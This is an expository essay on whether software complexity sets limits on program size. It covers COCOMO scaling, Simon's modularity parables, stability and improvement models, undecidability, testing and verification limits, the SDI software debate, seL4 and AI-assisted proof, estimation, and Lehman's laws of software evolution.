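The Center regards the first two factors as largely intrinsic to a project and the other three as within managers' control. If a project earned the best rating on those three and the middle rating on the first two, the exponent would fall to 0.98, and larger programs would cost slightly less per line than small ones. Few projects are likely to manage this, because the best rating for architecture requires a team to spend 40 per cent of its schedule on architecture and to have 120 per cent of the top architects it needs. Still, under the model,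 much of the extra cost of size is a practical limit that better organisation could reduce.

These coefficients are less certain than they look. The manual's example of an "average, large project" uses an exponent of 1.15, which would make the thousandfold larger program take 2,800 times as much effort. In another version of the model, described in the *COCOMO Reference Manual*, the exponent starts at 1.01 instead of 0.91, so even the best-run project would need slightly more effort per line as it grew. A database of actual efforts probably leaves out many abandoned projects, which would make it understate how much effort increases with size. The manual's chart of these effects stops at a million lines, far fewer than Linux has.

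Most of the 161 projects presumably used modular design already, so the exponent reflects the costs that remained despite it. The Center attributes these mainly to communication among people and to integration, which includes designing, maintaining and testing the interfaces between each piece and the rest. Brooks thought integration was expensive even for systems of modest size. In a later chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month*, he estimated that turning separate components into a coherent system triples the cost.

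Physical assembly can show a steeper rise. In de Weck's experiment with model molecules, the exponent was about 1.5. Some volunteers avoided much of the difficulty, and de Weck attributes this to their ability to see modules in the structure where others saw only a tangle of pieces.

### Simon's watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to show why modules help so much. Both made watches of about 1,000 parts, and both had to put their work down when customers telephoned. Whenever Tempus did so, his unfinished watch fell to pieces. Hora built stable subassemblies of ten parts, joined ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joined ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answered a call, he lost only the small assembly he was working on.

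If there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus finishes a watch without one in 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of his attempts, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but his chance of completing each one on the first attempt is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

The correct figure is about half that. In teaching notes for a course at MIT, Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with spotting the mistake. If p is the probability of an interruption, adding the last of k parts takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and each try requires the watchmaker to assemble the other k − 1 parts first. The expected number of steps is therefore

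S(k) = (1 + S(k − 1)) / (1 − p), which gives S(k) = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p

In Simon's watchmaker parable, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora needs 1,174, a ratio of 1,973. Simon got a different ratio because he multiplied by the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per completed assembly.

The advantage depends heavily on p. With one interruption per thousand parts, Tempus needs 1,720 steps and Hora 1,116. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster, at 1,000 steps against 1,110, because Hora has to join his subassemblies together. The extra work of modularity is worthwhile when something is likely to go wrong before the whole is finished, as is nearly always the case for large systems. If the watch had 10,000 parts and p were again 1 in 100, Hora would need ten times as many steps as for a 1,000-part watch at the same p, and Tempus would need more than 10⁴⁵.

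Programmers make mistakes, so it helps if they can finish a piece of a program, check it and then leave it alone. Simon's example of a safe fits this better than his example of watchmakers interrupted by telephone calls. The safe's lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the same lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the ten dials one at a time and needs only about 500 attempts.

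Real parts are seldom as independent as those dials, so Simon introduced a weaker idea, near-decomposability. A nearly decomposable system consists of groups of parts that interact strongly within each group and weakly between groups. His example was a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

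In the short run, an engineer can therefore study one room and almost ignore the others. In the long run, the other rooms matter only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. Simon admitted that such systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems. But he thought they were common in nature, because complex things have time to evolve only if they form from stable intermediate pieces.

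### Stability in large random systems

The ecologist Robert May reached a more worrying result in 1972, in a short paper asking whether a large complex system will be stable. Many ecologists had believed that a richer web of species was a more stable one. May considered a system of S parts, each of which would return to its normal state at a rate of 1 if left alone after a disturbance. Any part directly affects any other with probability C, the density of links. The effects are random, equally likely to push up or down, and have a typical strength σ. When S is large, such a system almost certainly recovers from small disturbances if

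σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly fails to recover if the left-hand side is greater than 1. Each part receives about SC influences. Because they are random they partly cancel, so their combined strength grows with the square root of their number. The system becomes unstable when this combined push exceeds each part's own tendency to recover.

If σ is 0.2 and each part affects a tenth of the others, the system is stable up to 250 parts and unstable beyond that. But if each part keeps ten links however large the system becomes, SC stays at 10 and σ√(SC) stays at 0.63, so the system can grow indefinitely without crossing the threshold.

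For most machines, a fixed number of links per part is the more realistic assumption. Counting four kinds of connection, the Wright brothers' aeroplane has only 7 per cent of the possible links among its 18 parts. At the same density, a machine with 18,000 parts would need about 5,000 links for each part, whereas most parts of a real aircraft touch only a few neighbours. Software has no such physical restraint. Almost any piece of a program can in principle use any other, so programmers have to limit the links deliberately.

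May's links are also random, while engineers choose theirs, and some links, such as those to a thermostat, exist to make a system steadier. His condition is therefore a warning about connections that nobody planned. Changes to a program can spread in a similar way. Suppose that each part has k links, and that a change to one part forces a change to each linked part with probability q. If kq is less than 1, one change results in an average of 1/(1 − kq) changes, including the original. If q is 5 per cent, that average is two changes with ten links per part and twenty with nineteen links. With twenty links, each change forces one more on average, so a small change can spread through the whole program.

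### How connections slow improvement

Even when a system is stable, its connections can make it hard to improve. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as n components whose costs add up to the cost of the whole. A component can also be a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a forklift might do at first and a conveyor belt later. Each component affects a cluster of d components, including itself, and improvement happens by trial and error:

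1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of components that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

In the simplest case, d is 1 and new costs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If a component costs c, a random draw is cheaper with probability c, and a cheaper draw halves the cost on average. Improvements therefore become rarer as the component gets cheaper, and after a large number of attempts t, the cost is roughly proportional to 1/t.

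When d components have to change together, a bad draw for one can cancel a good draw for another. If every component costs 0.1, an attempt succeeds one time in 10 when d is 1, one time in 50 when d is 2, and about one time in 940 when d is 4. Success also becomes rarer much faster as costs fall when d is larger. Halving every cost makes success half as likely when d is 1 and a sixteenth as likely when d is 4.

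In the long run these probabilities give a power law:

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component, and equals 1 in the simple case above. Halving the cost takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts. With γ at 1, it takes twice as many when d is 1, eight times as many when d is 3, and about a thousand times as many when d is 10. If γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20 per cent. That figure is typical of manufacturing records, where researchers use cumulative production as a substitute for attempts.

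The number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent. A technology with a million components can therefore eventually improve as fast as one with ten, provided that each component affects equally few others, although the slow period at the start lasts longer. If every component affects every other, however, d equals n. Halving the cost of a technology with a hundred components would then take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many attempts, so many that no firm could distinguish the slowdown from a fixed limit on improvement.

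In most designs, cluster sizes vary, and a few badly placed components can hold back the rest. A component's cost can fall when someone changes that component or another whose cluster includes it. Changes to small clusters succeed most often, so in the long run a component's rate of improvement depends on the smallest cluster it belongs to. The component whose smallest cluster is largest improves most slowly. McNerney and colleagues call the size of that cluster the design complexity, d*, and it replaces d in the exponent.

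In one simulated design of seven components, the slowest component to improve could do so only as part of a cluster of four, while the next slowest needed a cluster of two. As the other components became cheap, the slowest came to account for most of the total cost, which hardly moved for long periods and then dropped sharply whenever an attempt to improve that component succeeded. In another design, four components were equally slow, so their separate jumps averaged out and the total cost fell smoothly. Someone observing the first design during a flat period could easily conclude that it had reached its limit.

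The model leaves out much of what engineers do. Its attempts at improvement are random and make no use of earlier ones, and its network of connections never changes. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than this random search, and that many real improvements come from altering the network. A designer who separates the bottleneck from its neighbours lowers d* and speeds up later improvement.

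Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the central prediction on 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3 to 65 per cent a year. They could not obtain diagrams of the connections in most of these technologies, so they used patents. After reading 60 patents to find words that signalled interactions, they counted how often six of these words, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", appeared in about a hundred of the most-cited patents for each technology. Aircraft had the highest count and CT scanners the lowest.

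The model predicts that technologies with more interactions improve more slowly. Basnet and Magee found a correlation of 0.56 between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count, which accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation. The result supports the model, but the measure is crude. They had to drop genome sequencing because the chemical formulas in its patents distorted the count. Slow progress may also raise the word count, because inventors may write more about problems that have lasted a long time.

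### The tyranny of numbers

Electronics, one of the fastest-improving technologies, once seemed likely to be stopped by the connections between components. By the late 1950s engineers could design circuits with many thousands of transistors and other components, but workers had to wire them together, largely by hand. Jack Morton, a vice-president of Bell Laboratories, wrote in 1958 of a "tyranny of numbers". Every additional component cost money, took up space and needed soldered joints that could fail.

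The arithmetic is the same as for Tempus. If one joint in 10,000 is bad, a device with 1,000 joints works at the first attempt about 90 per cent of the time. A device with 100,000 joints works about once in 22,000 attempts. Better soldering would have raised the limit only in proportion to its reliability, so making each joint ten times as reliable would have allowed ten times as many joints.

The US Army backed a modular solution, the Micro-Module, in which components of uniform size with built-in wiring snapped together. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments thought this didn't address the underlying problem, which was the number of separate components. In 1958 he made a circuit with all its components in a single piece of semiconductor. The next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to form the connections on the chip too, as metal on its surface. Manufacturers could then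 print components and wiring together, and the cost and failure rate of each connection fell greatly.

The integrated circuit removed a limit that came from making connections one at a time, and the number of connections has grown ever since. Engineers in the 1950s must have thought this limit was intrinsic to electronics, but it lasted only a few more years. This is only one case, and people remember it because somebody solved the problem.

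Physics also makes chips easier to divide into modules than some other technologies. Basnet and Magee describe work by the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared chips with machines that handle large amounts of power. A logic circuit only has to pass on information, so its designers can make each stage draw almost no current from the one before, and the stages hardly disturb one another. To make a machine that transmits power efficient, designers must match each part to the next, so the behaviour of each part depends on the others. Side effects such as heat and vibration also grow with the power. Designers who must save weight often give one part several jobs, as when an aircraft's wing doubles as its fuel tank. Jet engines are therefore harder to divide into modules than microprocessors, however good their designers are.

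### Where modules leak

Even in software, where physical constraints matter less, modules are rarely as separate as they appear in a diagram. An interface lets engineers change the module behind it easily, but the interface itself is hard to change because everything else depends on it. The designers of the internet gave each address 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers agreed on a longer format in the 1990s, but much of the network still uses the old one because the benefit of switching depends on others switching too. Saltzer mentions an unconfirmed report that Windows 95 had to pass through the modes of much older systems each time it started, and that it needed features of early processors only for that.

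Designers also have to choose module boundaries before they know which changes will be needed. A firm might divide its payroll software by country, so that a new tax rule affects only one module. If the firm later employs people who work in two countries at once, the change affects several modules and may be harder to make than in a program without modules. Saltzer lists several arguments against hierarchy, including the difficulty of finding the right one among thousands that are equally plausible but wrong. He also reads Simon's thesis as a claim about which systems survive, and does not think it implies that designers should begin with a hierarchy.

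Some properties belong to the whole system rather than to any one module. Suppose a control computer has to finish its work every 10 milliseconds, and two modules each take 6. Each can pass its own tests with time to spare, but together they miss the deadline. The same can happen with memory, battery power or network capacity, which modules share even when they exchange no data.

Interactions between parts can also make a system unsafe. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that sensors in the legs sent a false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software treated it as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, and the software responded to a touchdown signal as intended. The fault lay in the combination, so it would have been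 hard to find by examining either part alone.

Simon's example of a building includes leaks of this kind, since heat eventually passes between the rooms. The weak links between modules may be safe to ignore in a project that lasts a year, but much less safe to ignore in a program that people keep modifying for thirty years.

### Whether modularity changes only a constant factor

A stronger objection is that modules only postpone the problem. In *Agentic Software*, Cao (2026) argues that complexity outgrows human understanding no matter what designers do, and that AI agents will have to take over. Cao claims, without offering proof or data, that modular design "reduces the constant factor but does not change the asymptotic behavior". It might make a system ten times simpler, for example, but complexity would still grow with size according to the same law.

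The paper's measure of complexity exaggerates how hard a system is to understand. It counts the possible patterns of interaction among n components, which number 2^(n(n − 1)/2), or about 35 trillion for ten components. But each pattern is a different possible design, and developers have to understand only the one they are building, which has at most 45 interacting pairs. Cao concedes that real systems do not realise every pattern, but still treats the total as a bound on how hard they are to understand.

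Whether the claim holds for pairs depends on how the designer divides the system. The table compares a design in which every part interacts with every other part and two modular designs. One modular design always has ten modules, which grow as the system grows. In the other, each module always has ten members, and ten modules form a larger module with one contact for each, as in Hora's watch.

| Parts | No modules | Always ten modules | Nested modules of ten |
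|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 49,545 | 4,995 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 4,995,045 | 49,995 |

Cao is right when the number of modules is fixed, because the saving is then about tenfold at every size and the number of interactions still grows with the square of the number of parts. With nested modules of a fixed size, the number of interactions among n parts is 5(n − 1), which grows only in proportion to n, and the saving rises from tenfold to a thousandfold as the system grows. Modularity can therefore change the law of growth. Hora's method changes it even more, from an exponential number of steps to a linear one.

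The COCOMO data are also evidence against the claim. If modules reduced effort only by a constant factor, and effort still grew with the square of size, the fitted exponent should be near 2, but it is near 1.1. An exponent above 1 suggests that real projects fall somewhat short of the ideal in the last column, where each module needs only one contact, however much it contains.

Cao's claim is more plausible for properties of the whole system. If developers have to recheck an entire program after every change, a program ten times as large needs about ten times as many checks, and each check takes ten times as long. The total checking time therefore rises about a hundredfold, however neatly the developers have divided the code. Faster computers and automated tests shorten each check, but only by a constant factor. To do better, developers need to know which parts of the program a change cannot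 affect, so that they can safely leave those parts unchecked.

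## What cannot be proved, tested or estimated about large software

Work that the mathematician Alan Turing began in 1936 shows that no automatic tool can identify, for every program, exactly which parts a change could affect. This result applies only to tools that must give exact answers for every program. It does not show that nobody can ever be sure what a large program will do, although people sometimes conclude that it does.

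### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or will run for ever. Turing proved that no program can decide this correctly in every case:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program H, which takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program stops on that input.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D asks H whether P stops when its input is its own text. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops.
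3. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D stops, D loops for ever. If H reports that D loops for ever, D stops.
4. H is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs compute. His theorem implies that no tool can determine, for every program, whether it always computes the correct tax. The theorem applies only to questions about a program's behaviour, so a tool can still easily check whether a payroll program's text contains the word "tax".

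Suppose a tool could determine whether any given program computes the correct tax. To find out whether an arbitrary program P stops on an input x, someone could write a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then runs a payroll program known to be correct. The new program computes the correct tax only if P stops on x, so checking it with the tool would solve the halting problem for P.

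These theorems rule out a single method that always gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove that particular programs are correct. A program that only counts down from ten to zero clearly stops, but nobody knows whether a program will stop if it searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The answer would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Engineers can avoid writing programs like the second one. For example, they can give every loop a counter that falls on each pass and cannot go below zero, and write down the argument that the loop must therefore end. Finding a proof may be hard, but a computer can check a finished proof step by step.

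A tool can also be useful without always being right. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021) describes a 2001 automatic analysis of the Linux source code that found a high density of bugs, especially in device drivers. Rice's theorem does not rule out such tools, because they miss some faults and raise some false alarms.

### Too many states to examine

Turing's proof applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program that receives no new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, someone could run the program until one of these happened, but there are far too many states for this to be practical. A program with n yes-or-no variables can have up to 2ⁿ states, which is 1,024 for ten variables and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. This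 growth is called state explosion.

Even a small piece of code can have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. *Large Limits to Software Estimation* (Lewis, 2001) points out that a complete table for a function of two 32-bit integers would need 2⁶⁴ entries. Checking them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. In parallel programs, the order of steps can also vary. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 trillion.

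Other engineers also face enormous numbers of possible conditions, but they can usually infer how a product will behave in one condition from how it behaves in similar ones. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explains that continuous functions describe most traditional products, so a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. A bridge that holds a 20-tonne lorry will also hold a 15-tonne one, but a program that handles 10 records and 20 records may still fail on 16. Computer chips are not continuous either, but they consist largely of repeated copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. As Brooks also pointed out, software has little such repetition.

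Model checking automatically explores every state that a simplified version of a system can reach. An engineer describes the simplified system and a property it should have, such as two trains never occupying the same stretch of track. If the property fails, the model checker prints the steps that led to the failure. To reduce the work, a checker can skip orderings of events that make no difference, or use one logical formula to represent a huge set of states. Engineers can also replace a temperature reading that has billions of possible values with "safe" and "too hot".

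By 1990 such methods could handle some systems with more than 10²⁰ states. But each additional variable can double the number of states, and a simplified model may leave out the detail that causes a failure. Theorem proving avoids enumerating states because a general argument can cover every case, as in school algebra. According to Heiser, it can deal with infinitely many states but is very labour-intensive.

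### What testing can establish

Most developers instead rely on testing, which examines only a sample of cases. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. He also pointed out that large programs need very reliable parts, for the same reason that large hand-wired circuits needed very reliable joints.

If a program has 1,000 parts that are each correct with probability 0.999, and errors in different parts are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 37 per cent. People still use imperfect programs every day because many faults are harmless or appear only in rare circumstances. For most purposes, a program's failure rate matters more than whether it is free of faults.

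Testing cannot establish the reliability of software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered the standards expected of aircraft controls. If a system fails on average once in a billion hours, a tester running one copy would wait about 114,000 years on average to see a failure. Running ten copies at once would reduce the wait to about 11,400 years, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

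Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how a program improves as developers remove its bugs. Removing six bugs had reduced one program's probability of failure per input from near certainty to less than one in a thousand. If this trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reduce the program's chance of failing during a ten-hour flight to one in a billion. Finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years.

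Testers could reach the same standard in 1.3 years for a system that receives only one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate a billion hours of service in 33 years, but passengers would bear the risk of failure during that time, and the developers would probably change the software. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest".

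A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but testing it before use cannot establish that it does.

### Parnas on missile defence

This distinction was central to a dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the "Star Wars" programme that followed President Reagan's call in 1983 to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Its computers would have had to track thousands of objects, distinguish warheads from decoys, and direct weapons at the warheads. In June 1985 David Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, resigned from the panel advising on the programme's computing, arguing that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software.

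Parnas thought that large programs become reliable only through use. Companies release them when the rate of new errors found in testing is low enough, then correct the errors that users find. Programmers had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to make changes, and had left debugging notes on the walls of trucks carrying computers in Vietnam. The first realistic test of a missile defence program would be a nuclear war, which would end too quickly for anyone to repair the program.

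The designers also could not write a trustworthy specification, because they would not know what decoys the enemy would use, how many targets there would be, or which parts of the system would survive the first attack. A mathematical proof would therefore help little, since the program might satisfy its specification and still fail. Besides, the proofs Parnas had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines.

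The AI researcher John McCarthy said in a draft reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no principle of computer science limits the size of programs that can be made reliable. His example was AT&T's telephone-switching software, which had about ten million instructions and worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that large programs need a full rehearsal. But AT&T could correct faults while the network was running, and no enemy was trying to defeat it. In January 1990, a fault in AT&T's updated switching software spread from switch to switch and disrupted its long-distance network for about nine hours.

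Parnas had argued that the usual evidence of reliability would be missing. His argument did not need a theorem setting a maximum size, and McCarthy was right that none exists. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), written by the rest of the panel Parnas had left, gave a more direct answer. The panel agreed that any system of useful complexity contains errors, and saw relatively inflexible limits on the complexity and reliability of software. It therefore recommended redesigning the defence so that its parts depended less on each other. Close coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent and made the system much harder to test. If the parts worked separately, engineers could test a few and infer how the whole would perform, much as they could estimate a missile force's hit rate from 16 hits in 20 trials.

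That inference holds only if failures are independent. If every satellite runs the same program, one flaw can disable them all. Butler and Finelli raise a related problem for systems that compare the results of separately written programs, because nobody can assume that different programmers make unrelated mistakes. The panel also recommended extensive simulation, but a simulation can include only the decoys its designers have thought of.

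The Eastport Study Group pointed out that a system can tolerate errors outside its most critical parts. Software faults had delayed launches of the Space Shuttle, but its ascent and descent code had never had an error in flight. However, about twenty flights without a failure are too few for statistics alone to rule out a failure rate of one flight in eight. Confidence in the code had to come mainly from knowing how its developers had written and checked it.

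Three years later, Congress's technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, published *SDI* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, the study concluded that the defence would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it. The United States never built the full system, so neither side's prediction was tested. Parnas's argument remains strong for any system that must work the first time against an opponent who can prepare surprises, but it is much weaker for software that people can try out, correct and use again.

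### The seL4 kernel and the cost of proof

In 2009 a group in Australia passed the 500-line limit that Parnas had observed by completing a proof for the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is a small operating-system core that leaves most other services to separate programs. Klein (2009) describes the result as functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's code always follows a high-level specification of its behaviour. This implies that the kernel will never crash, provided that the hardware and the unproved code behave as the proof assumes.

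Trustworthy Systems, the research group responsible for the seL4 microkernel, counts 8,700 lines of C in it, of which the original proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code it covered. People wrote it by hand, and a computer checked it. The whole project took about 25 person-years. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that cover the binary code the processor runs and the kernel's rules on access.

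Testing had found 16 bugs in the kernel. According to Heiser (2009), the proof work then found 160 more in the C code, about one for every fifty lines, and about 150 each in the design and the specification. Of the project's 25 person-years, he attributes 12 to the proof and 10 to general tools. He estimates that repeating the verification would take about six person-years, close to the four to six that ordinary engineering of such a kernel requires.

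Even at that lower rate, proving forty million lines of Linux correct would take about 32,000 person-years, more than six times the effort spent on OS/360. The proof would be over a billion lines long. The effort would probably be greater still, because the designers of seL4 shaped their kernel to make it easier to prove, and because Linux developers would have to repair the proof after thousands of changes in every release. This is a practical limit, and it depends heavily on the price of human labour.

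### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems could reduce the work that formal proof requires. In 2025, *VERINA*, by Ye and colleagues, tested language models on small programming problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. With one attempt per problem, the best model wrote satisfactory specifications about half the time but completed fewer than one proof in twenty. Later that year, *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, by Bursuc and colleagues, supplied formal specifications and asked models for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27 per cent of the problems in Lean and 82 per cent of those in Dafny, whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically. The two studies used different problems, so their results don't measure progress from one to the other.

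In early 2026 Lean's developers reported a larger example, in which Anthropic's Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing the compressed data always returns the original. A compression library is still much smaller than an operating system, and its purpose is unusually easy to state.

AI-written programs often break things that used to work, but a proof checker rejects an invalid AI-written proof just as it would a person's, so users do not have to trust the AI system. If AI systems could do all the work that went into seL4's proof and tools, the project's 25 person-years would fall to about three. That would make proof practical for many programs that now rely on testing. Rice's theorem would still hold, since AI systems are programs too, but developers need proofs only for the programs they choose to write.

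Developers would still have to decide what to prove. Suppose a developer specifies only that a sorting program must put its output in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The developer also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input. An AI system can prove that a program meets the weaker specification without detecting that this requirement is missing.

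Much worse omissions are possible in larger systems. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Its designers let it act repeatedly, and on a single sensor, because they expected pilots to recognise and counter any malfunction quickly. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS had done what its specification required, so a proof that it met the specification would not have prevented the crashes. Proofs that take less work therefore ease the practical limit on checking programs against specifications, but do much less about errors in the specifications themselves.

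### Whether anyone can estimate the work

If it is hard to be sure what a program must do, it is also hard to predict how long it will take to write. Lewis claims that objective estimates are impossible in principle. His argument uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million ones in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a program that prints a million random digits has to contain more or less the whole list.

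No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program might be only a few thousand bits long, so the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction.

Lewis then reasons that development time depends on a program's size, and that nobody can compute the smallest possible size in advance, so nobody can objectively predict the time. By "objective" he means that anyone following a fixed procedure would reach the same estimate. He also shows that no estimator can come within a fixed distance of the true complexity for every input.

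This argument proves less than it seems to. Developers seldom write the shortest possible program, and Lewis cites an experiment in which programs written to the same specification varied tenfold in length. An estimator also doesn't have to work for every conceivable program to be useful. An insurer cannot calculate when each customer will die, but can still predict how many will die next year. Developers can likewise compare their estimates with the time projects took, as the makers of the COCOMO formulas did. Lewis accepts that approximate estimators may be useful and should be judged by their results. He also accepts that a company asked to write the same program again has a good basis for an estimate.

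The results he cites are better grounds for caution than the theorem. When Chris Kemerer tested four estimating methods on 15 completed projects, their average errors ranged from 85 per cent to more than 700 per cent. Estimates are least reliable for the new parts of a project, because a routine that looks simple may contain an unsolved problem. Parnas reached a similar conclusion from his work for the Navy, where good design depended on experience with similar systems. This practical limit is most severe for projects that nobody has tried before.

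### Intractable problems and more intelligent machines

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Some people use it to argue more broadly that even a very intelligent machine could do little better than people, because many important problems are intractable. Ramez Naam makes this kind of argument about designing minds. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the reasoning in order to attack it. According to the argument, most tasks that matter are intractable except when they are small, so the best problem-solver can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals. It therefore gains only slightly more, and its advantage makes little difference even in the long run.

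The table shows the strongest part of this reasoning. It gives the size of the largest problem a computer could solve with more computing power, if the largest it can solve now is size 100.

| Work grows in proportion to | n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand times more computing | 100,000 | 3,162 | 1,000 | 110 |
| A million times more computing | 100 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 120 |

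When work grows exponentially, doubling with each unit of problem size, a millionfold increase in computing power adds only about 20 units to the largest problem that can be solved. Gwern replies that complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as efficient code and specialised chips, and that an AI system could also acquire more computers. These improvements allow much larger problems in the first three columns of the table, but only slightly larger ones in the last.

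His point about approximation matters more there. The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city, and all known methods that guarantee an exact answer take exponential time in the worst case. Yet researchers have solved one case with 85,900 cities exactly, and have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Real cases are often much easier than the worst ones, and a delivery company would gain little from making its route 0.05 per cent shorter.

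Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. He compares Magnus Carlsen's best chess rating, 2,882, with the 3,358 of a leading program in 2016. The difference implies that the program would score about 94 per cent against Carlsen in single games and win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Chess and Go are both very hard in the theoretical sense, but machines now play both better than humans.

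Approximation does not help with every problem. A code-breaker who has most of a secret key right may still be unable to read any of the message. No known method can break a well-designed cipher in a reasonable time on ordinary computers, but as Gwern points out, intelligence agencies rarely need to break one. They steal keys, tamper with computers before delivery, or exploit mistakes in the software that uses the cipher.

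## How large systems have grown, and where projects have failed

The systems people have built are better evidence of whether software stops being workable at some size than results about proof, testing and estimation, which do not give such a size. Manny Lehman and László Bélády began collecting this evidence at IBM in the late 1960s, when they studied successive releases of OS/360. Brooks reported in *The Mythical Man-Month* that the number of modules grew linearly from release to release, but the number altered in each release grew exponentially. If that had continued, every release would eventually have altered every module.

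### Lehman's laws of software evolution

Lehman had turned these observations into five laws by 1980 and later extended the list to eight. He meant them for programs that people use in the real world, where needs keep changing. The law of continuing change is that such a program must keep changing or become steadily less useful. The law of continuing growth, a later addition, is that the program must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users. The law of increasing complexity is that a program becomes more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent this.

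Together these laws describe how a program's growth could slow. Mens explains that new functions add dependencies among the program's parts, and that controlling these dependencies takes developers more and more effort. If developers neglect this work, the program becomes less reliable and harder to change.

In 1996 the Polish computer scientist Władysław Turski put the brake into a formula. He assumed that every release takes the same effort, E, and that the difficulty of adding to a program rises with the square of its size, S, because of the interactions among its modules. Each release then adds E/S²:

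S(next release) = S + E/S²

In several commercial systems that Lehman's group examined in the 1990s, size grew over many releases roughly in proportion to the cube root of time. At that rate, a program that reaches a certain size after one year reaches twice that size after eight years and three times that size after 27. Growth slows sharply under this formula, but it has no upper limit.

### Tests on open-source programs

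Linux did not follow Turski's curve. In 2000 Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu of the University of Waterloo measured 96 versions of the kernel and found that its growth was speeding up. Without comments and blank lines, its size fitted

lines = 0.21d² + 252d + 90,055

where d is the number of days since version 1.0 appeared in March 1994. Extended to late 2026, the formula gives about 33 million lines. Slashdot's count of 41.6 million comes to about 31 million without comments and blanks. The two counts don't cover exactly the same files, so the close match is partly luck, but the formula has held up remarkably well for a quarter of a century. On Turski's curve, a kernel that began in 1991 and had 1.6 million lines of code in early 2000 would now have only about 2.5 million.

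The difference is probably due mainly to Turski's assumption of constant effort. Linux began with one programmer and now has thousands. More than half of the code that Godfrey and Tu measured also consisted of drivers, which rarely interact with one another. Linux therefore shows that a program can keep growing if its workforce grows and much of the new code stays separate. Because nobody has a full record of the effort, its growth does not show whether a new line takes more work than it used to.

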